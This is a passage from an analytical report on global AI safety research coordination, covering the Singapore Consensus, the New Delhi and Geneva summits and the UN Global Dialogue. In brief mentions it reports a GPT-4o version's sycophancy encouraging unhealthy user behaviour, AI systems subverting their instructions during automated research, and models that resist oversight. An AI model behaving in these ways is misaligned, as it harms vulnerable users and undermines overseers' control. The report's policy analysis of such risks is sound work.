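Half of the 16 government employees worked for Singapore. The safety institutes of Britain, Japan and South Korea sent staff, as did the EU AI Office, and someone from Inria took part. All these bodies belong to, or are connected with, the network of institutes founded after the Seoul summit. China is outside that network, but its representatives in Singapore included two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to the industry ministry. India's information technology ministry sent one official.

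No American federal agency appears on the list for either year. When Tegmark said after the first meeting that "the Americans and the Chinese agree", he could only have meant researchers and companies, because the American government had not joined the agreement.

Company participation changed more than government participation between the two meetings. In 2025 the Chinese contributors came from universities, research institutes and Concordia. In 2026 Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei also sent people. Since companies decide who can study their models, their attendance would probably help a future joint project more than another dozen academics would.

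National academies had no role as organisations. Two people from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, including Yi Zeng, contributed in 2025, but none appears in 2026.

### The four areas

The contributors limit themselves to technical research on general-purpose AI, leaving out AI policy and narrow systems such as self-driving cars.

Risk assessment covers ways to find out how likely and severe a harm is. These include tests of models, studies of how people are affected, and secure arrangements that let outsiders examine a model without being able to copy it. Development concerns how to specify what a system should do, build it accordingly and check the result. Control covers monitoring AI systems in use and intervening when they behave badly.

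Societal resilience, the fourth area, means preparing society for failures and misuse that nobody managed to prevent. The first edition covered it briefly in the chapter on control, but the contributors later gave it its own chapter because misuse had grown. They cite an estimate that the number of photorealistic AI videos appearing to show child sexual abuse rose by more than 26,000% between 2024 and 2025.

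The second edition is also more useful to a funder than the first. For most subjects, it briefly describes what changed in the past year, what the research can offer and what stands in the way. The contributors question how much practical value there is in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model represents ideas internally. They also consider mathematical proofs of safety impractical for today's frontier models. In 2024 the G7 science academies wanted developers to give such guarantees before release.

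The companion report, on AI agents, deals more with present practice than with future research. It lists ten principles for managing agents' risks. "Least privilege", for example, means giving an agent only the access it needs for its task, and "traceable identity" means that people can find out which agent did something and on whose behalf. Good tools already exist for some of the principles, but those for many agents working together are still largely a subject for research.

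### Three of the priorities

#### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one that anybody can download and modify. The contributors estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. A company can filter requests and block users when it runs a model itself, but not when people run the model on their own computers, where they can also retrain it to remove its safeguards.

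Researchers do not know how to remove a dangerous ability from an AI model permanently. "Unlearning" methods, which try to erase a subject from a finished model, have generally withstood only a few hundred steps of hostile retraining. A more promising approach is to keep dangerous material out of the original training data. In one experiment, models trained on data filtered to remove text on biological hazards were more than ten times as resistant to relearning the subject as models with safeguards added afterwards. Researchers do not yet know which other abilities filtering can prevent, or how to filter accurately across many languages.

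The contributors want research on better filters and unlearning, and tests in which evaluators retrain a model to be harmful before its release. University groups can do the tests and much of the work on unlearning, because they can download the models. Studies of filtering are harder for them because they require training new models from scratch, which is slow and expensive, so this work needs developers or a public computing centre. Countries could also divide it fairly easily by language, as the safety institutes did when they tested safeguards.

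#### Effects on vulnerable users

Chatbots have encouraged delusions and self-harm in some users. Part of the cause is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests missed excessive sycophancy in a version of GPT-4o, and the model then supported unhealthy behaviour in some users.

Researchers lack good measurements of how often people become emotionally dependent on chatbots, who is most at risk and how months of use affect users. Some evidence is available, however. One group analysed posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT and found that talk of emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before journalists reported it.

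The contributors propose studies that, like drug trials, would start with a few people under close observation and expand gradually. They also want quick, broad checks for unexpected risks before a model's release, and ways to notice during use that somebody may be in trouble.

Psychologists and hospitals could run the trials, and an agency that funds medical research would be the obvious funder. Companies would have to provide usage records in a form that protects privacy. But none of the contributors is listed as working for a hospital or health agency. Computer scientists and policy specialists wrote the list, so it may not reach the people who would have to do this research.

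#### AI research done by AI

Developers generally use their most capable models internally before releasing them. According to the contributors, in 2026 this use extended across whole companies and included building new models and checking their safety. Outsiders can see very little of this use, and even the developers may find it harder to understand their safety checks as they hand more of them to AI.

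Nobody has good measures of how far AI research has been automated or how much this automation speeds up progress. The contributors suggest several, including how companies divide research work between people and AI, how often AI systems subvert their instructions, and whether automated safety research is keeping pace with automated capabilities research. They also want researchers to assess how plausible an unmanageable acceleration is and how soon it could happen.

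Only the companies have the necessary data. A university economist could define a measure but would depend on companies for the numbers, which they may not want rivals to know. Governments could require companies to report the data, and the contributors ask policymakers for more transparency of this kind. The US government, which sent nobody to Singapore, is best placed to obtain the data from most of the leading developers.

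### Areas of mutual interest

An area of mutual interest is a research subject on which rivals can cooperate without losing much competitive advantage. It is usually compared to safety in aviation, where Boeing and Airbus share information even though they compete for customers. The idea matters for any joint research involving the United States and China, since neither government will fund research that it knows will strengthen the other.

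The contributors take the idea from *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). Five of its 22 authors also contributed to the first Singapore Consensus. The paper notes that rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Both sides gained from avoiding an accident, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

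Cooperation on AI safety could go wrong in four ways, according to Bucknall and colleagues. It could:

- make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways;
- help a rival catch up or move ahead;
- expose secrets about other important technology;
- give a hostile partner the chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They applied these tests to four fields. They found verification (ways to check that a claim about an AI system is true) and shared protocols less difficult. Shared infrastructure and model evaluation seemed harder to them, but they did not rule out either.

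Rival countries could fairly easily cooperate on a common standard for reporting AI incidents. They would agree on what counts as an incident, how serious it must be and whom to tell. This mostly means writing down existing knowledge, so it should not improve anybody's models. Officials can leave out sensitive details, and nobody needs access to a rival's systems. The main danger is that a government will push for rules that suit its own companies, as some have done in other standards bodies. Singapore's foreign minister has since called for common rules and testing standards, in September 2026, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026). A month later its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot scheme for incident reporting, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier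 AI safety* (2026).

Research on getting the best possible performance out of a model in a cyberattack is unsuitable for joint work. Evaluators need these techniques to find out what a model can do, but they also make the model more useful to an attacker. One technique for improving performance, telling models to "think step by step", began as a simple way to get better answers, and some developers later built it into their products. The partners might also have to discuss weaknesses in their own networks, and a shared test could give each side access to the other's systems.

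Some evaluation, such as testing for biased or false answers, involves few secrets, so a government would have to judge each project separately. Even verification can cause problems, because a device that checks how somebody uses AI chips may require detailed knowledge of the chips.

The Singapore contributors have become less careful about what they call an area of mutual interest. In the first edition, Song and colleagues applied the term to some research on dangerous capabilities but warned that methods for drawing out more dangerous abilities could be sensitive to share. The 2026 edition calls better evaluations of such capabilities an area of shared global interest and omits the warning. The general definition in 2025 covered information that developers would benefit from sharing, while the 2026 definition covers information with "minimal downside risks". Low risk is a weaker reason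 to cooperate than a benefit, and a finance ministry would want to know about the benefit.

Bucknall and colleagues did not try to measure the benefits either. Their conclusions are the reasoned judgement of people who mostly favour cooperation, and an intelligence agency applying the same four tests might approve much less of it.

### How far it is a consensus

The organisers wanted agreement before anybody arrived. SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the official page for the 2025 conference, states that one aim of the document is to "demonstrate substantial consensus" on important research. This aim is legitimate, but it encourages writers to keep what everybody can accept and drop what divides them, as sherpas do when they draft a summit declaration.

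The choice of participants also made agreement easier. Most people who travel to a conference on AI safety already think the subject deserves more research. Arvind Narayanan, the Safety Report adviser who is sceptical of catastrophic scenarios, is on neither list. But some contributors, such as Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, are better known for work on present harms, and the 2026 edition includes passages that critics of the field might have written, such as a warning against research called safety work that mainly makes models more capable.

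Contributors to the first edition spoke for themselves, not their employers, so the presence of OpenAI and the Japanese and South Korean institutes does not mean that these organizations accepted the priorities. Neither edition reports a vote.

The conclusion of the 2026 edition covers disagreement in two sentences. Bengio and colleagues write that there was a high level of agreement and useful discussion of "some points of disagreement", then admit that not all contributors agree on how to prioritise the research. They do not say who disagreed or about what. Contributors seem to have had no way to record an objection, whereas the Safety Report provides one.

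The disagreement about priorities is a serious limitation, because agreeing on them was the purpose of the meeting. The main text of the second edition covers 21 subjects, from training data to institutions for AI agents, without ranking them. The contributors do describe preventing misuse, making open-weight models safer, and testing models that resist oversight as especially urgent after the past year's events. They also sort the research directions into seven policy areas, such as cyber misuse and child safety, but this grouping helps officials only once they have chosen which problem to work on.

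In child safety, for example, the contributors consider the science fairly mature and blame the continuing harm on slow adoption of existing methods. A funder could reasonably conclude that research money should go elsewhere. The contributors do not draw that conclusion, though a list of priorities ought to help funders make such decisions.

The organisers could have ranked the 21 subjects by asking each of the 100 or so participants to divide an imaginary $100 million among them. The average for each subject would show how much the group favoured it, and the spread would show how much participants disagreed. For example, a subject would average $5 million if everybody gave it that amount, but also if a quarter of the participants gave it $20 million and the rest gave nothing. Comparing the results for Chinese and American participants, or for company staff and academics, would show whether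 the consensus holds across the groups that matter most. People tend to favour their own fields, so a funder should treat the results as advice.

Self-interest is a problem even without a ranking. Both editions recommend "assistance games", in which an AI system has to work out what a person wants. Stuart Russell, a member of both committees, helped develop them. The idea may well deserve support, and anyone expert enough to sit on the committee will have research of their own to defend, but the published process includes no rule for handling such conflicts of interest.

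The contributors showed that scientists from rival countries and competing companies can accept the same description of the field. Davies quotes Xue Lan of Tsinghua University calling this a promising sign in a time of geopolitical fragmentation. The shared list is progress from the Bletchley summit, which produced no such list. However, although the Consensus catalogues research topics well, it doesn't rank them for a funder choosing what to support first.

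### Whether anybody has paid for the research

Neither edition contains budgets or commitments. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, a commentary by IMDA representatives on the OECD's website, presents the first edition as a roadmap for research and a common language for cooperation. The commentary also calls that edition a living document and expresses hope that Southeast Asian countries will use it to coordinate their work. No group of governments has formally endorsed either edition, although the UN Development Programme, IMDA and the Singapore AI Safety Hub, a local non-profit, worked to connect the 2026 discussions with the UN's Global Dialogue.

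The best evidence of funding is Teo's speech of 18 May 2026, in which she said that Singapore was encouraged by "offers of funding" for global research projects prioritised through the Consensus. She named no donor, sum or project, and the offers may not have led to grants. No call for proposals citing the Consensus is publicly known, so there is no clear evidence that the list has reached the third stage of coordination.

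Some funders are paying for research on subjects on the list. Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* announces up to $10 million for research on the risks of many AI agents interacting, with grants of up to $1 million each. (ARIA is the British government's agency for high-risk research.) The topic closely matches a section of the 2026 edition, but the foundation introduces the fund by describing a world with millions of agents, not by referring to Singapore.

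All three of its named partners had staff at the 2025 conference. The conference may have influenced them, but it is at least as likely that they were already interested in the subject and helped put it on the list.

The same doubt applies to the safety institutes. The Singaporean and South Korean test of whether agents leak data fits the 2026 priorities well, but the two institutes published their first results in January, four months before the second meeting. Singapore AISI also lists a 2026 exercise in which participants from 14 countries across Asia and the Pacific looked for data leaks in AI applications, in English and regional languages. Singapore had already organised a regional challenge of this kind, so it would probably have held this one without the consensus.

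## The New Delhi summit of 2026 and the preparation of Geneva 2027

In January 2026, while Singapore's government was still considering a second edition of its list of safety priorities, India was finishing its preparations for the fourth AI summit. The organisers were mainly concerned with who benefits from AI, so although they gave science its own working group, the group dealt with using AI to make discoveries and did little on AI's risks.

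### Who came

The India AI Impact Summit ran from 16 to 20 February at Bharat Mandapam, a convention centre in New Delhi, and the leaders met on the last two days. It was the first summit of the series in a developing country. *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Rai, 2026) reports delegations from over 80 countries, about 20 heads of state and about 300,000 participants. The number of participants does not indicate the size of the negotiations, because the public could attend and the site included an exhibition of 50,000 square metres, according to the Embassy of India in Manila's *AI Impact Summit 2026*.

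President Lula of Brazil and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the summit. India's Press Information Bureau had expected more than 40 chief executives. Prime Minister Narendra Modi posed for photographs with the heads of several large AI companies. Researchers held their own symposium on 18 February, the day before the leaders met.

The organisers divided the agenda among seven working groups, which they called chakras. *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, a detailed page by the Indian internet policy specialist Sunil Abraham, lists most of the co-chairs in the table. The last column shows what each group contributed to the declaration.

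| Working group | Indian co-chair | Other co-chairs | Result mentioned in the declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human capital | T. G. Sitharam, technical education council | Philippines, Rwanda | Principles on retraining and a workforce playbook |
| Inclusion | Rajesh Aggarwal, disability department | Switzerland, Nigeria | Platform for exchanging knowledge |
| Safe and trusted AI | Balaraman Ravindran, IIT Madras | Brazil, Japan | Trusted AI Commons |
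| Science | Abhay Karandikar, science department | Canada, Singapore | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
| Resilience and efficiency | Pankaj Agarwal, power ministry | France | Principles on efficient AI and an infrastructure playbook |
| Access to AI resources | Saurabh Garg, statistics ministry | Egypt, Kenya | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| Economic growth and social good | Debjani Ghosh, government policy institute | Netherlands, Indonesia | Global AI Impact Commons |

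Abraham names Ajay Sood, the government's principal scientific adviser, as chair of the science group, but the official page lists Karandikar. Of the seven Indian co-chairs, only Ravindran, a member of the UN scientific panel, was working at a university.

### The declaration

Ninety countries endorsed the declaration, along with the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, according to the official text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). The countries include the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gives an earlier total of 88 and reports that the text came out late on Saturday 21 February, a day after most people expected it.

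The American signature is the most surprising, because the United States had refused to sign in Paris and had voted against the UN's scientific panel only nine days earlier. But the New Delhi text requires very little of its signatories. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, and the signatories promise to respect national sovereignty and recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". Britain had complained in 2025 that the Paris text lacked practical clarity. The New Delhi text is no more practical, which gives some support to the suspicion that Britain was following Washington in Paris.

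The negotiators left the words "safety" and "risk" out of the declaration. Ravindran's group had worked on "safe and trusted AI", but the matching section is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". In New Delhi, governments also did not mention the UN panel, presumably because the Americans would have objected. They had reaffirmed their commitment to the panel in Paris, when it was still being planned, and it now had members.

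At a session on the role of science in international AI governance on 20 February, Guterres had argued for the opposite approach, calling for governance rooted in scientific evidence and human rights, according to *AI Governance Must Be Firmly Rooted in Scientific Evidence and Human Rights*, a summary by NeGD, the Indian government's e-governance division. The declaration does not mention human rights either.

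Safety was more prominent in the summit's programme than in its declaration. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit of companies and civil society groups, held an official session on monitoring AI agents, with speakers from Microsoft, Google DeepMind and the Frontier Model Forum. Afterwards, the Partnership's *Building Momentum* praised the declaration for emphasising data on how people use AI and for supporting multilingual models. Either would have been a useful research priority, but neither appears in the official text, so the organisation may have had another summit document in mind.

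### The science working group

IndiaAI's *Science Working Group*, the official page of the summit's group on science, explains that discoveries increasingly depend on large datasets and computing power, which scientists in many countries lack. It adds that results are hard to trust when other researchers cannot reproduce them. The organisers wanted openness, reproducibility and safety to become normal practice in research that uses AI.

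The official schedule lists one meeting, on 8 January 2026 at IIT Bombay, a leading engineering university. The IT ministry organised it with the university and the state of Maharashtra as a one-day public conference that people could also follow online (Press Information Bureau, *Conclave on AI for Science Sets the Agenda*, 2026). Six weeks later, the group had half an hour on the summit programme to present its results.

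Its main result was the International Network of AI for Science Institutions. *Minister Josephine Teo's Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (Singapore Ministry of Digital Development and Information, 2026) describes this as a virtual network on a shared digital platform. Members would exchange methods and examples, pool resources, publish openly, and look for research partners and funding. For instance, a laboratory in Nairobi that wanted to use AI to predict crop disease might find a partner in Singapore that had already built a similar model.

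In the summit declaration, governments only "take note" of the network's establishment. Diplomats use this phrase to acknowledge something without approving it or promising to support it, so the Singaporean ministry overstates the network's status when it describes its establishment as endorsed at the summit. Nobody has publicly announced a host institution, a budget or a list of members, and there is no public record of any joint project since February 2026.

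The lack of money is disappointing because two of the three co-chairs came from bodies that pay for research. Karandikar runs India's Department of Science and Technology, which funds a good deal of Indian science. Canada gave its role to the International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public body that supports research in developing countries. IDRC planned to bring funders and researchers together during the summit, and it already runs a programme on AI for development with the British foreign ministry. Either body could have opened a small call for proposals from network members, but neither is known to have done so. IDRC's existing grants may well reach some of the same scientists.

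Some of the safety research at the summit took place outside the working groups. IDRC's programme included the launch of a Global South Network on AI Safety and Evaluation, an alliance of research and civil society organisations that wants to study AI systems under the conditions in which people in poorer countries use them. In joint tests, the safety institutes found weaker protection against misuse in Kiswahili than in English, which suggests that such research is useful. Singapore also used the summit to announce, independently of the declaration, its second meeting on safety research, which it held that May.

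### Shared computing and tools

The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI deals with access to computing and is meant to widen access to "foundational AI resources" and support local innovation. Twenty-two countries signed it, according to *Strategic outcomes of the India AI Summit* (2026), an article in Organiser, a Hindu nationalist weekly friendly to the government. If the figure is right, about three-quarters of the countries that endorsed the declaration did not sign the charter, although it is voluntary and non-binding.

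The declaration specifies neither how much computing time richer countries will share nor which body will allocate it. Because processors are scarce and expensive, a university in a poor country will get the hours it needs on a particular machine only if somebody gives it priority over other users. The charter may encourage governments to offer computing time later, but it does not create a shared computing programme.

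The Trusted AI Commons is closer to ordinary safety research. It is a collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices that anyone can adapt. A regulator in a small country could save a lot of time by starting from somebody else's test, if someone keeps the collection up to date. The declaration does not assign anyone to maintain it or provide money for the work.

Companies and investors, by contrast, brought large sums, which Fortune put at $200 billion in its headline. As in Paris, most of the money was for industry. The magazine judged the week to be "thinner on binding commitments".

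### The research symposium

The Research Symposium on AI and its Impact took place on 18 February. The Indian government organised it through the IndiaAI Mission, its national AI programme, with IIIT Hyderabad, a technical university, as academic partner. IIIT Hyderabad's *Research Symposium on AI and its Impact (RSAI 2026)* describes the event's purpose as turning advanced research into practical results.

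Researchers made more than 250 submissions, according to IANS's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026), and the organisers chose 30 posters for a track reserved for the Global South. The programme included keynotes, discussions of open questions at the frontier of AI, and panels on developing countries. Dataquest's *India to champion edge AI solutions with real-world impact* quotes P. J. Narayanan, a former director of IIIT Hyderabad, as saying that the programme was meant to "spur dialogue and discussion".

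Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also gave a keynote on AI as a tool for discovery at a research session during the summit, with Ravindran as moderator, according to AI Spectrum India's *Demis Hassabis highlights AI driven scientific discovery at research symposium*. DeepMind is a natural choice for this subject because its system for predicting protein shapes is probably AI's best-known scientific success. DeepMind also sells AI, so a government that wants independent advice on which scientific uses to fund should ask others too.

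Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, stated the clearest preference. According to NeGD's *India to Champion Edge AI Solutions with Real-World Impact*, he said that India would champion edge AI, meaning models that run on a phone or other local device instead of in a data centre. This is a sensible priority for a country where many people have cheap phones and unreliable connections. But he was speaking for India, and other governments did not adopt this priority in the declaration.

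The symposium took place after the working groups had finished and just before the leaders arrived, so, like the science days near Paris, it came too late to influence the declaration. The organisers do not seem to have turned the papers into a list of priorities or a call for proposals. The symposium was probably more useful for people looking for collaborators, especially those who rarely get the funding or visas to attend conferences in Europe and America.

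### The part played by academies

The Indian National Science Academy had no known formal role in the summit. The government took its scientific advice from its science department, the technical universities and individual professors.

A committee of the Indian National Science Academy helped organise a conference on AI and open science in New Delhi in June 2025. NIPGR's *Research AI Summit 2025* announced the conference, which had no connection with the intergovernmental summits despite its name. That November, the academy discussed digital infrastructure and health data with Britain's Royal Society. The two academies' *Joint statement from the co-Chairs* recommends digital public infrastructure that is "scalable, secure and socio-culturally inclusive", which is close to what the organisers of the 2026 summit wanted. The statement came early enough for officials to use it, but nothing shows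 that they did.

In June 2026, four months after the summit, the academy held an online forum for the science academies of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, and some partner countries. Participants reviewed a draft declaration on AI for sustainable development that covered shared infrastructure and data platforms, according to Asianet Newsable's *BRICS Science Academies Forum 2026 on AI for sustainable development* (2026). BioSpectrum India's *10 countries come together to draw up roadmap for Global South* (2026) lists participants from Brazil, China, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa, Belarus, Nigeria and Vietnam.

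The forum was the academies' own version of the New Delhi agenda, and it included China and Russia, whose academies are not in the S7. The academies could have had more effect by meeting in the autumn of 2025, when the working groups were starting, but the academy planned the forum around the calendar of BRICS, which India chaired in 2026.

### Who had influence

The main criticism from civil society is that India invited many people to speak but gave them little influence. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that the summit included more civil society groups and academics from developing countries than its predecessors. But it describes a "participation paradox", in which organisers invite these participants onto panels but exclude them from setting the agenda and writing the texts. Civil society representatives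 could not attend on the day of Modi's speech, when heads of state and company executives were in the hall.

The critics work for the Global Network Initiative, which promotes free expression and privacy, and for a research centre at the National Law University in Delhi. They held an official side event for more than 400 people, so the organisers had not excluded them entirely. Their complaint about the day of the speech is specific and quite serious. Their broader claim that academic discussions hardly affected decisions is harder to prove without knowing what the negotiators read, but the timing of the symposium supports it. Hickok and colleagues also point out that nobody formally tracks whether governments keep their promises from one summit to the next, and they want a more permanent structure for the series.

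The organisers had a good answer to another criticism, that they had abandoned safety research in favour of development. They argued that scientists without computing power or data cannot work on anybody's priorities. According to IDRC, India asked for results such as scientific collaboration among developing countries and fairer access to AI infrastructure. Modi had already argued in Paris that AI governance should go beyond managing risk, according to MP-IDSA's *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection from the think tank Carnegie India, Singh likewise credits the summit with prioritising questions that the earlier, safety-oriented meetings had not.

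Access deserves a place among research priorities, and the first summits neglected it. But widening access does not determine what researchers should study. The Nairobi laboratory with new computing time might work on crop disease, or on whether chatbots give dangerous medical advice in Kiswahili, and a funder would still have to choose. Governments can widen access and set research priorities at the same time. They could have used one sentence of the declaration to support the new safety network for developing countries, which would have suited India's theme.

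### Switzerland's plans

Guy Parmelin, the Swiss president, announced in New Delhi on 19 February that Geneva would host the next summit. The Swiss government, the Federal Council, had said in January that it would fund the summit from its existing budget and other sources. Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, said in a speech in Geneva in July that the summit would take place on 21 and 22 June 2027. Switzerland wants to include developing countries in AI and to improve the links between rule-making, science and practical uses, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

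On 12 August, the Swiss government set its aims for the Geneva summit. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and there are two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity and progress for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The word "safe", which was absent from the New Delhi text, has returned. Both priorities are broad enough to include almost any research subject. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications, officials deliberately left room for changes in the technology. The government also hopes for partnerships and initiatives that last beyond the summit.

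The Swiss Federal Council appointed the particle physicist Fabiola Gianotti as its delegate to carry out its aims for the Geneva summit. She was director-general of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. According to the Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), she will help decide the summit's strategy and practical focus, bring in prominent participants and encourage possible initiatives.

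No earlier host had put a scientist of Gianotti's standing in charge. France's envoy, Anne Bouverot, came from business and public policy, and Britain's Matt Clifford was an investor. Gianotti also knows better than most people how countries fund research jointly, because CERN's member states contribute every year to machines that all their physicists can use. But she had a large permanent budget at CERN, while the main event in Geneva has only about 6 million francs, which Rösti has admitted is rather little.

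### Swiss universities and academies

At a forum in Bern in September, Rösti said that Swiss business and research should mainly provide the "innovation" half of the theme, while the state takes care of "trust", according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). He said the most important goal was to show that Switzerland is the best place to invest in AI projects. France had similar hopes for the Paris summit. A professor in this role is there partly to advertise the country, and so is poorly placed to tell ministers that a popular line of research is not working.

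Swiss institutions have AI expertise and computing power to share. ETH Zurich and EPFL, the two federal technical universities, helped develop Apertus, an open language model, and the national supercomputing centre in Ticino runs Alps, a large supercomputer. According to Digital Watch's *Welcome address*, Switzerland has also launched the International Computation and AI Network with its technical universities, two supercomputing centres and foreign partners. This network could help put India's charter into practice if Switzerland offered a fixed share of computing time to researchers in poorer countries.

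Researchers can already take part in the preparations. The government invited ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation, to hold a workshop in Zurich, where about 40 people from government, business, universities and civil society discussed what the summit should achieve. Two senior Swiss diplomats moderated it, and someone from the computing network at ETH helped run the group discussions, according to Digital Watch's *ICT4Peace hosts workshop to support preparations for Geneva 2027 AI Summit*. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) reports that participants were frustrated by summits that produce principles without putting them into practice, and wanted Geneva to go beyond declarations. They also praised Swiss research but complained that investors were too cautious to bring inventions to market.

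Other events in the official "Road to Geneva" series are open to researchers too. In *AI Sovereignty*, EPFL's Center for Digital Trust (C4DT) announces a conference on how Switzerland can depend less on American and Chinese AI. The conference's recommendations are for a Swiss national strategy, so other countries may have little use for them. The association digitalswitzerland, whose members are companies and institutions, presents an AI action plan for Switzerland as its own contribution in *Switzerland to Host the Global AI Summit 2027 in Geneva* (2026).

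The government has not announced a formal role for the Swiss academies. They could still ask for one, since most of the negotiations are presumably yet to come. The UN's AI for Good summit and a symposium on participatory AI research will take place alongside the Geneva meeting, according to an event listing by the Social Science Research Council. Both will probably come too late to affect the declaration.

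### The motion in parliament and the host for 2028

The best chance of new money is in the Swiss parliament. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of its lower house, writes in the November column *Parldigi direkt* (Andrey, 2026) that members from every parliamentary group have put forward a motion asking for a more ambitious summit and the funds to match. He adds that the government hesitated at first but now recommends that parliament accept the motion. If both chambers pass it, the government must act, though parliament would still have to approve the spending.

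Andrey has two ideas that would affect research. He wants Switzerland's cybersecurity test institute to become an independent AI laboratory, comparable to the Swiss laboratory that analyses chemical and biological agents. He also proposes a decentralised "CERN for AI", to which Switzerland would contribute Apertus and Alps. The laboratory would be easier because Switzerland can build it alone. A CERN for AI would also need funding from other governments, and Andrey names no partner or sum. Gianotti may be the right person to ask those governments, but she has only until June.

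The United Arab Emirates will host the summit in 2028. In February it also announced that it would co-host the Geneva meeting, though Hickok and colleagues still described this as unconfirmed in March. Parmelin had said he looked forward to working with the Emirates, but the Swiss plans published in August do not mention a co-host.

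## The Global Dialogue, the rival coalitions and the leaders' talks of 2026

Switzerland is preparing its summit while governments also discuss AI in many other forums. Between June and November 2026, these included the G7 summit in Évian, the United Nations, a Chinese-led organisation, an American-led coalition, two meetings of the American and Chinese presidents, and a video conference hosted by Norway and Finland. The participants overlapped only partly and disagreed about what was most urgent.

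### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the UN's scientific panel presents its findings to governments, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the ambassadors to the UN from El Salvador and Estonia, chaired it. Delegations from 163 countries came, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. That is nearly twice as many countries as endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 member states sat at the same table, but that is the number entitled to attend. More than 60 ministers and 1,000 organisations also took part.

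The participants discussed four themes: AI's opportunities and wider effects, the AI divide between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight. Roberto Viola, speaking for the European Union, stressed the need for a credible, independent scientific baseline. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and deploying AI in ways that preserve liberty.

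In the six months before the meeting, the organisers collected over 1,500 written submissions. They asked respondents to choose up to four urgent priorities from seven themes set by the General Assembly:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI;
- capacity-building;
- AI's social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications;
- compatible approaches to governance;
- human rights;
- transparency, accountability and human oversight;
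- open-source software, open data and open models.

CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, chose the first four. Research was not on the list, though respondents could raise it under several of the themes.

Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. Capacity-building means giving a country the computers, data, trained people and public bodies it needs to develop AI or judge it for itself. Many governments lack most of these, so their ranking is unsurprising. The South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), from an organisation of developing countries, calls capacity-building key to using AI for development and asks for financing and measurable progress.

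The ranking may exaggerate the disagreement. Because respondents could choose four themes, a government could pick both capacity-building and safety. If 80% of governments picked capacity-building and 75% picked safety, and the figures for companies were reversed, the two groups would have different top themes but nearly the same level of support for each. Tanner and colleagues give no percentages, so the real gap could be this small or much larger.

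The ranking presumably also weighted Germany and a small island state equally, although only Germany has a large research budget. It is therefore a better guide to what the UN can agree on than to what funding agencies will pay for.

Most governments at the UN would probably show little enthusiasm for a common research agenda limited to safety questions. One way to win more support is to pay scientists in poorer countries to do some of the safety research. A team in Dhaka, for example, could learn to test chatbots' medical advice in Bengali, and its results would help any developer with users in Bangladesh. Each test would probably cost more at first than at an established institute in London, because some of the money would pay for training. Safety researchers would have to accept the extra cost, and development ministries would have to agree to a narrower choice of subject.

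The co-chairs' summary is closer to the governments' preference. According to the abstract in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs saw emerging agreement in four areas: AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights (especially the protection of children), and the need for international cooperation. The abstract does not list safe and trustworthy AI, one of the meeting's four themes, as a separate area of agreement. It does not list research as one either, although the co-chairs call for sustained investment and knowledge-sharing.

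The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, about a month before the Geneva summit. Before then, the UN panel plans short briefs on AI and the environment, child safety, and how well governance instruments work. Researchers in these subjects therefore know roughly when governments will want their results. But the General Assembly has authorised no later sessions, and the panel's members serve for three years, so the panel could still be producing evidence after the Dialogue it was meant to inform has ended.

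The most direct proposal for joint research that week came from outside the Dialogue, at the UN's AI for Good summit, also in Geneva. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology asked organisations around the world to pool their benchmarks and capacity to evaluate models. The network of AI safety institutes, which excludes China, already does similar work. If the Chinese initiative attracts members, there may be two sets of shared tests whose results are hard to compare.

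### China's organisation

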